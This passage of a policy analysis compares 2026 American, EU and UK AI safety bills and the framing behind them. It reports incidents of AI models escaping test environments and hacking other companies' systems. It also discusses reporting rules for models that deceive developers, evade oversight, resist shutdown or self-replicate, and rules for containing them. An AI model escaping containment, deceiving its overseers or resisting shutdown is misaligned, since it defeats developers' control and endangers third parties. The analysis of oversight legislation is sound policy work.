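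*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revision is the least demanding of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do before selling a drug. Both would leave testing to independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

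The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could use these powers to stop a company from fully automating its AI research. No other bill addressed such automation as directly. Most of the Act's requirements would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

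*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, barely mentions rival countries. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" and welcomed that the bill left room for Utah's own safeguards. Beyer came closest to the older language when he hoped for "an age of responsible AI innovation".

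| Bill | Main power over developers | State frontier-safety laws | How far it had got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Block a release | No override | Referred to committee; expired in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | No release without joining federal tests | No override | Apparently still in committee |
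| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Fines | Overridden for three years | Discussion draft; part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Suspend a model in an emergency | Overridden | Referred to two committees |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Block a release | Overridden | No published text |
| MONITOR Act (late 2026) | Approval before release | Stronger laws survive | Introduced |
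| Revised FRONTIER Act (late 2026) | Block a dangerous model | Stronger laws survive | No committee vote reported |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Safety standards; block a release | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

These bills are good evidence of what sponsors wanted to propose, but not of what Congress would accept, because none of them reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### Incidents involving AI agents

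Sponsors began citing real incidents to argue for their bills. When the FRONTIER Act came out, Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". Four months later, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Schiff described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as "science fiction come to life".

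This supports the focus-group finding that people take the catastrophic-risk frame more seriously when it rests on a documented case. It also helped sponsors, because opponents could no longer dismiss loss of control as pure speculation.

The incident Houchin mentioned probably had much less effect on the text of her bill. House staff had produced the final version by July 22, and they could hardly have written its detailed rules on verifiers and emergency orders in two or three days. The bill grew out of the June draft and the comments on it, so the incident gave its sponsors a better argument for provisions they had already chosen.

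Incidents may have influenced the later bills more. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That provision is an unusually good fit for a case in which a model hacks another company. But the Senate talks show that an incident doesn't determine how legislators define a problem. After a summer of news about AI systems escaping human control, Cruz was still talking about biological and nuclear threats.

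### Support from AI companies

AI companies made some provisions easier to support. OpenAI had backed the audits in the Illinois law that spring, and in September Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. In December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control of the future, although Brockman had also helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future.

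Once large developers accept outside audits in principle, a legislator who supports audits no longer has to choose between safety and the industry. The debate then turns to how independent the auditors should be and what they can make a company do. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so audits might begin before Congress acts. A statute would still matter because a later president could drop that demand.

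### What the change in party control explains

The bills' treatment of state laws followed the political situation more closely than their wording did. In June, when Republicans controlled the House, Trahan was working with a Republican who wanted preemption, and her draft would have overridden a wide range of state laws. The July bill would have overridden fewer. Her new version, released after Democrats won Congress, leaves stronger state laws alone. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he hasn't formally joined the new version.

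The simplest explanation is that after the election, Trahan no longer needs Republican committee chairs to give her bill a hearing, so she can offer them less. The election can't be the whole reason, because safety groups had been attacking the override since June and Maloy, a Republican, also supports a bill without the override.

The change in wording doesn't explain the stronger provisions nearly as well. Obernolte and Trahan appealed to much the same mix of safety and American leadership in June and July, even though the bill's powers and its effect on state law changed. Romney's bill had a more aggressive competition title than any of its successors, yet it would have let officials block a model and send people to prison. The latest sponsors talk less about rivals, but they started doing so after the incidents and the election, when they had less need to reassure opponents of regulation.

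A Democratic majority will find it easier to hold hearings on these bills than to enact them. Any bill that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate and almost certainly the signature of President Trump, who has repeatedly asked Congress to override state AI laws. The preemption clause therefore has a good chance of returning late in the negotiations, even if every bill now leaves it out. Representative Moran has urged fellow Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast, so sponsors who need votes from both parties will probably go back to promising both safety and leadership.

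## The same choices in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Much of what happens to American AI bills depends on American institutions, such as the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the First Amendment. The European Union and the United Kingdom make laws differently. In the EU, the European Commission proposes legislation, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text. In the UK, a government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the timetable and can usually pass what it introduces. If rules protecting children still do better than other rules there, American procedure can't be the only reason they do better in the United States.

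### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act puts its heaviest general requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations. It has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It presented the package as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness", according to its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). This is a variant of the American competition frame that stresses the cost of regulation more than the danger from a rival country.

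The ban on "nudification" apps came later. Early in 2026 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused global outrage by producing sexualized images of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). In March members of the European Parliament added a ban to their version of the omnibus, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also accepted the delay but gave it fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the start to depend partly on when technical standards were ready. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7. The omnibus entered into force on July 27 as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

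| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus | Who proposed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Commission; Parliament fixed the date |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Commission; Parliament fixed the date |
| Ban on AI for nudification and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | Parliament |
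| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged | No change |

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defends the delay mainly on practical grounds. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Those problems existed regardless of views on competitiveness, so the EU might have postponed the duties under a different frame too.

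The ban requires more of AI developers than the American TAKE IT DOWN Act does. It covers apps built to undress people, as well as any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose developer lacks adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards could include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. In practice, a company has to find out what its system can do before selling it, much as California's vetoed AB 1064 would have required. The ban protects adults as well as children, and women are mentioned specifically.

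Framing the ban around sexual abuse therefore helped get a new duty for developers into an amendment meant to reduce their burdens. But the duty applies only when a company puts a system on the market or into service, and according to the text, the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the underlying capability. A developer could comply fully without ever checking whether its model deceives the people testing it.

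The ban probably made the package easier to defend. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped lead the negotiations, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". It's less clear that the ban was a concession to win support for the delay, in the way that the White House exempted state child-safety laws from its proposed preemption. The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, and there is no public evidence that Parliament would have rejected the delay without the ban.

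### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The omnibus left in place the part of the AI Act that most resembles American catastrophic-risk laws. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice that most leading developers have signed lists loss of control among the risks they should assess.

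The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Its AI Office started enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The omnibus gave the office more authority over products that companies build on their own models and required the Commission to give it enough staff.

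The amendment weakened a requirement already in force. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change has little to do with systemic risk, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, is slightly too generous when it says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

The EU presented the AI Act as a law about the single market, health, safety and fundamental rights, and none of the three American frames describes it well. Yet its duties on systemic risk are in some ways stronger than those in California's SB 53. This is a problem for Nate Soares and others who want sponsors to name the catastrophe, because a general safety law included rules relevant to misalignment without making catastrophe its main subject.

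The systemic-risk duties may have survived for reasons unrelated to framing. They took effect months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, and they affect only a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk duties affect far more European businesses. The hardest bargaining was apparently over rules that mattered to European manufacturers. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but couldn't agree on how to treat products already covered by EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They eventually moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own safety law.

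### How the Online Safety Act lost its duties to adults

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) began as a broader bill. The version ministers introduced in March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks to adults from certain legal but harmful content, such as encouragement of eating disorders, and to state in their terms of service how they treated that content. Platforms could have chosen to leave it up, so the duty was closer to publishing a safety framework than to censorship.

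Free-speech groups feared that platforms would delete too much as a precaution. The Online Safety Bill had been stuck since that summer, and the government wanted to make it easier to pass, according to Brookings' *U.K. government purges legal but harmful provisions*. In November Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, removed the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. She called them an "anchor" that had stalled the bill, LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill* (2022) reported.

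Adults would still have some protection, because platforms would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service and let adults filter what they saw. The government also planned to make encouraging self-harm a crime.

The UK government strengthened the bill's protections for children. In *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, it kept the duty to protect them from legal but harmful content and added requirements for platforms to publish their assessments of the risks to children and explain how they enforce age limits. The announcement also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people said social media companies should have a duty to protect children. All the poll results in the announcement were about children.

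Ian Russell had campaigned for the bill since his 14-year-old daughter, Molly, died after viewing self-harm content online. He said that removing a whole clause could only be "a watering down". But LBC also quoted him as saying that the "most important" thing was for the bill to keep moving so it could become law the following year. Anton Leicht expects American children's groups to react similarly if a children's bill loses a frontier clause.

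This is one of the clearest cases of a provision for everyone disappearing while a similar one for children survives, because both were in the same bill under the same minister. But it doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the free-speech argument was stronger against the adult duties. Many people who accept limits on what a 13-year-old reads would object to the same limits for adults. The case also shows that free-speech arguments can narrow a bill without a First Amendment or a court ruling.

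### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a very large majority, and in July the new government promised in the King's Speech, which sets out legislative plans, to seek "appropriate legislation". By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. It did not face a 60-vote threshold like the US Senate's, so its priorities explain the delay better than procedure does.

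Ministers acted sooner on AI and children. In February 2025 they introduced a crime bill with a new offense of making, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. That November they proposed letting approved testers check whether models could produce such images, which is legally risky because creating the images is a crime. The proposal treats model testing as a child-safety measure, but it allows testing without requiring developers to do it. In February 2026 the government said it would make all AI chatbots follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content.

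The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child sexual abuse material, discovered 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2023, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Inquiry finds UK government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*. Ministers resisted some demands even on this issue. A committee of MPs had called the Online Safety Act "already out of date" on generative AI, and Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) describes the government still pushing back in May 2026.

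The government has given several reasons for not introducing a frontier bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the fall of 2026 that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that isn't a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

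In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the government to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that it wasn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Few bills from backbenchers become law without government support.

Parliamentary committees wanted legislation too. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and said the government had focused on the benefits for growth. The government replied in November, emphasizing the role of existing regulators. The same month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protections in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including those in independent checks on safety claims,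 mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, liability, and powers to halt a model's release. The country's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but companies cooperate voluntarily.

### International principles first

Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke frankly about the danger of AI in an exchange with MPs on November 30, 2026. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He also said some people at AI companies had told him that governments needed to intervene (transcribed by Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

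Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will adopt when Britain leads the group in 2027. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies.

When MPs asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the G20 summit in November 2027. There is a reasonable case for putting international principles first, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, but Britain could regulate foreign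 developers that sell models in its market while it negotiates, as the EU already does.

Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions that the bill would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The bill's security framing led to an incident reporting requirement, but the reports would cover cyberattacks and come from essential services and data centers, so a developer wouldn't have to report that its model had deceived its testers.

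For Soares, Burnham's speech is an encouraging example of candor. It hasn't yet produced a law, but it is too recent to count as a failure.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Two cases can rule out some explanations but can't measure how much framing matters. They aren't fully independent of the American record, because many of the same companies lobby in Washington, Brussels and London, and the Grok scandal affected all three. Nobody has seen a text of the UK bill, so it's impossible to tell which provisions would have survived.

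The measures differ in difficulty. Child sexual abuse images were already illegal in Britain and across the EU, so banning tools that make them was a fairly small step. A law on frontier AI needs new definitions, a regulator with technical expertise and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Legislators might have passed the easier measure first regardless of how it was framed.

Lobbying could explain the European delay at least as well as framing does, since so much of the bargaining concerned manufacturers' products. It could also explain why there is no British bill, but so could ministers' own belief that AI will bring growth.

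Pressure from the United States is another plausible explanation in Britain. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to a briefing from the Parliament of Australia. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Britain still hadn't signed a Finnish-led declaration that AI should remain under human control. But Burnham was evidently willing to disagree with President Trump in a speech, if not yet in legislation. That same month he called for global AI standards at the United Nations, hours after Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

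American pressure might also have slowed child-safety rules. In February 2026 the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity named after Molly Russell, complained in *A roadmap for a better online future* that "geopolitical headwinds" had stalled progress on online safety. But American pressure poorly explains what the EU chose to postpone. The US government had more reason to want a delay in the systemic-risk duties, which fall mainly on American companies, but those duties stayed on schedule.

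## What the record predicts for each safety measure

Comparing bills that frame the same measure differently is the closest legislative history comes to a controlled test, though an imperfect one because sponsors pick frames to suit their provisions. Four of the eight safety measures have come up often enough to compare: a duty of care, audits, incident reporting and the power to stop a product.

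### Duty of care

Legislators have replaced the duty of care with some form of duty to have safety policies and follow them, both in bills about children and in bills about catastrophe. The House made this change to KOSA in the KIDS Act, and California made it to SB 1047 in SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk, is stronger but has a similar weakness. Under the July text, a very large developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about its outside verifier's recommendations. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when a developer must take corrective action.

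The duty of care has advanced further in child-safety bills than in frontier AI bills. The Senate passed KOSA with a duty of care in 2024, while no frontier AI bill with one has reached a vote in either chamber of Congress. Britain kept platforms' duties to protect children from legal but harmful content and dropped the equivalent duties to adults. The child-safety frame therefore probably helps, but it hasn't been enough to get a duty of care through Congress, and the duty it helps covers only minors.

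Democrats have begun to propose broader liability. In the fall of 2026, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, Maria Cantwell published a separate plan for catastrophic risks.

### Audits

Audits have a mixed record under both frames. The KIDS Act kept a third-party audit, but California removed one from its chatbot law, SB 243. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require audits, while Illinois enacted an audit requirement in SB 315. The audits that survive mostly check whether a company has obeyed a rule or followed its own plan, and legislators have been much less willing to let an auditor judge whether the plan is good enough.

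A catastrophic-risk bill has one practical advantage here because it covers few companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, defended it as applying to a "handful of companies" and not to startups. A yearly audit costs a frontier developer very little relative to its revenue, but a children's bill may cover hundreds of app makers, and some of them would struggle to pay for an audit.

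### Incident reporting

Legislators accept incident reporting under every frame, but the incidents that must be reported differ from frame to frame. A 1998 law makes online services report child pornography they discover. Britain's pending cyber security bill would require reports of serious cyberattacks. The three state frontier laws require reports of catastrophic harm and of certain kinds of deception by a model.

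Incident-reporting bills framed around security move quickly when they require little. One such bill would have had officials study voluntary reports of AI incidents. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote in September 2024, five days after its introduction, as Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) records, but the bill went no further. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a mandatory version in June 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no later action.

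### The power to stop a product

American officials have used only national-security law to take a leading AI model off the market. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic. Congress also used a security argument to force the sale of TikTok. Both powers depend on a foreign owner or user.

Legislators who want to protect children usually ban a type of product instead of letting officials judge individual models. The EU's ban on nudification apps works this way, and so would the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors. Companies can tell fairly easily whether such a ban applies to them, which may be why legislators find it more acceptable.

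Bans on releasing dangerous models have repeatedly failed in bills about catastrophe. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred unreasonably risky releases, and Kathy Hochul negotiated a similar ban out of the RAISE Act. But proposals to stop dangerous models have continued. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In November 2026, California released recommendations for mandatory state safety standards and emergency shutdowns.

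Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a legislature can authorize a shutdown in a single sentence, but someone still has to recognize when a catastrophe is imminent. When a bill is framed around competition, officials can look up who owns a company, but when it is framed around catastrophic risk, they have to interpret evidence about how a model behaves, which they have little practice doing.

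### Predictions for the eight measures

The predictions below run to the end of 2028, shortly before the Congress elected in November 2026 ends. High confidence means a chance of about 80 percent or more, moderate means about 65 percent, and low means slightly better than even. Some predictions apply only if Congress passes a law on frontier AI, which is uncertain.

| Measure | Frame that has carried it | Closest enacted precedent | What legislators usually cut | Prediction | Confidence |
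|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Minimum standards for the plan | Congress or a fourth state requires them | High |
| Incident reporting | All three, for different incidents | RAISE's 72-hour rule | Incidents that hurt nobody | Any federal frontier law includes it | High |
| Whistleblower protection | Catastrophic risk | SB 53 and SB 315 | Staff outside safety roles, or the whole section | The first federal frontier law leaves it out | Low |
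| Independent audits | Catastrophic risk, sometimes child safety | SB 315 | Judging whether the plan is good enough | Congress or a second state requires frontier developers to have compliance audits | Moderate |
| Liability or a duty of care | Child safety | SB 243's right to sue | The general duty to be careful | More states allow lawsuits over specific violations, but Congress enacts no general duty for frontier developers | High for states, moderate for Congress |
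| Power to correct or block a model | Competition | Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Bans on unreasonably risky releases | Any federal frontier law includes a short-term emergency power | Moderate |
| Chip and computing controls | Competition | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Limits that both chipmakers and the White House oppose | Congress further restricts chip sales to China | High |
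| Government testing and security standards | Competition | Security rules for Pentagon AI contracts (2025) | Mandatory tests | Security rules for contractors expand, but Congress doesn't require a government test before every frontier release | Moderate |

The prediction about whistleblower protections is the least certain. Obernolte and Trahan included these protections in their June draft, which borrowed provisions from several bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, they left the protections out of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes them as the June draft's best-designed provision. It notes that employees could still report an incident confidentially under the new bill, but would not be protected from losing their jobs for doing so.

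A change of frame can't explain why the whistleblower protections were omitted, because both texts were about catastrophic risk. The sponsors may have expected another bill to cover whistleblowers. If so, the protections could easily return before a final vote.

Support from children's groups is the best reason to think some of these predictions are too cautious. On September 16, 2026, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI (ARI, 2026). Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter alongside groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk. The letter described these demands as the minimum for a federal framework and listed more rules on children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention.

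Anton Leicht expects children's groups to give up a frontier clause if it threatens their own bill. The letter is some evidence against that, but the groups gave up very little by signing it. A better test would come if the White House offered them KOSA in return for dropping the audits.

### The texts that cover deception

A sponsor has trouble fitting a model that deceives its developer before release into either of the more popular frames, because the deception doesn't harm an identifiable child or help a foreign rival. Legislators have still written several definitions that cover this kind of deception.

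SB 53 makes deception a reportable incident under three conditions:

- The model must deceive its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.
- The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The last condition excludes many incidents. If a model hid a failed test from the engineers checking its code, the developer could reasonably decide that this created no risk of mass death. The same behavior might be dangerous in a more capable model, but the state wouldn't necessarily learn of the incident.

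The July FRONTIER Act copies this definition almost word for word. It would also count any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, while the state laws require a death or injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so developers and officials could disagree about which events qualify. Trahan's November revision also addresses deception and near misses.

Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further. A developer would have to report behavior suggesting that a model was trying to deceive its evaluators, evade oversight or resist being shut down, without having to show that the behavior made a catastrophe more likely. It would also have to report a model that showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, if that ability could have serious implications for public safety or national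 security.

The bill also covers near misses, meaning serious harm that was likely to happen and that only luck or someone outside the company prevented. This category is useful for misalignment because a company's safeguards can fail completely without anyone getting hurt, and a rule limited to actual injuries would not cover that warning sign.

| Text | Behavior the developer must report | Main exclusion | Deadline |
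|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deception that shows greater catastrophic risk; loss of control that kills or injures | Deception in a test designed to provoke it | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The same deception; any loss of control | The same, for deception only | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to deceive, evade oversight or resist shutdown; near misses | Behavior that only such a test produced, unless it suggests similar behavior in deployment | 7 days |
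| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain serious incidents | Most events during structured testing | 15 days |

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation, so the event "may not itself qualify for a shutdown order" under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. The sponsors cited the incident when they announced the bill, but their draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports. When they drafted it, they were probably picturing a model already in use.

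Under SB 53, the need for a report would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI itself and how much that increased the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is a natural example of loss of control. Moran's bill would almost certainly require one, since it covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to other systems. Its near-miss clause might also apply, because Hugging Face said it had contained the activity itself.

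### Rules that would keep a model contained

A report normally reaches the government after a model has already escaped or deceived someone. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include rules for preventing escapes. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), he said in August 2026 that the bill assumed companies would work with outside experts on containment, but he hoped to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines". He was still asking for advice on how to write them.

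This kind of rule has a poor record. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, for example, was never enacted. Containment is more likely to become a topic that developers must cover in their safety frameworks than a technical standard they must meet. Each developer would then decide how strong its barriers should be, unless the Commerce Department set a minimum.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who belong to different parties, sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which has stalled. The text on Congress.wiki would require officials to summarize what their tests find about scheming and self-replication, and to recommend permanent federal oversight within 360 days. Officials would also have to consider "potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arrive. No other federal bill discussed here suggests that the government might take over AI development.

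### What would survive under another frame

If a sponsor rewrote these provisions as a children's bill, the requirement to report near misses could stay, because a parent would want to know that a chatbot had almost talked a 15-year-old into self-harm. The requirement to report dangerous capabilities could also stay if it covered capabilities such as producing sexual images of minors.

A bill framed around child safety would lose most of the deception clause. A sponsor could argue that a model is dangerous to children if it behaves well in a child-safety test and badly afterward. That argument would justify a report on deception in that test, but not a report on a model that hides its attempts to copy itself. Containment would be even harder to justify, because children don't use the systems that a developer keeps inside a test environment.

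A bill framed around competition would keep more of the safety measures. Theft of model weights and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons are already national security concerns. Reports on automated AI research would fit too, though officials who want to beat China might treat the progress they describe as a success. A containment rule could partly survive as a security standard, because some barriers against intruders also help contain a model. Officials would care about a model's deception mainly if they suspected a foreign government of tampering with it.

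Moran's bill is the best evidence that a bill written in security language can cover misalignment. It would apply to models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and it would have the Commerce Department notify the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees, among others. Yet deception and resistance to shutdown come first on its list of reportable behavior. However, instead of appealing to rivalry with China, Moran said he wanted AI to flourish "but not without accountability and not without human oversight", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

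The bill also makes a large concession to developers. Officials could use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting rule itself, but not otherwise to regulate the company or take action against it. This might make companies more candid, but a regulator who read five reports of deception from one developer couldn't use them to impose stricter rules on it. The bill is still a proposal with one sponsor, so Congress hasn't shown that it would accept the deception clause.

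### One reporting rule in three bills

A rule could cover models that only a company's own staff use. It would require the developer to send the government an assessment of the risks from these models every three months, and to report within 72 hours if one of them gets around the company's oversight. Both requirements resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act.

In a child-safety bill, the drafter has to connect a rule on unreleased models to minors, so the rule would cover internal versions of products that children might later use. The bill would go to Energy and Commerce in the House, and to Commerce or Judiciary in the Senate. Developers would correctly object that no child can reach an unreleased model, and app makers would complain about having to report on every prototype. The committee would probably limit the rule to a safety assessment shortly before release, or follow the state chatbot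 laws that exempt internal systems.

A state couldn't easily protect the broader rule on internal models from federal preemption by calling it child protection. The July FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws protecting minors but override state reporting rules on catastrophic risk, and a court would probably put the broader rule in the second group.

In a competition bill, the rule would cover internal models that a rival country might want to steal. The sponsor would try to attach it to the annual defense act through the Armed Services committees. Developers would worry about handing over a list of their most valuable secrets, and some members would object to burdening American companies during a race with China. A likely compromise would require companies with Pentagon contracts to report thefts, attempted intrusions and disloyal employees confidentially. They would still have to report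 a stolen model within 72 hours, but probably not a model that had deceived their own staff.

In a catastrophic-risk bill, the rule could stay almost as written. It would apply to the largest developers, and the bill would go to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, as the FRONTIER Act did. Trade groups would call the risks speculative. The White House might support the rule only if it replaced the state versions, but replacing them might lead safety groups to oppose the bill.

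Negotiators would probably keep the quarterly assessment, since California, New York and Illinois already require something similar. They would be more likely to narrow the 72-hour report to deception that raises the risk of catastrophe. The company would write both documents, so officials would depend on its staff to notice the deception and judge it serious enough to report.
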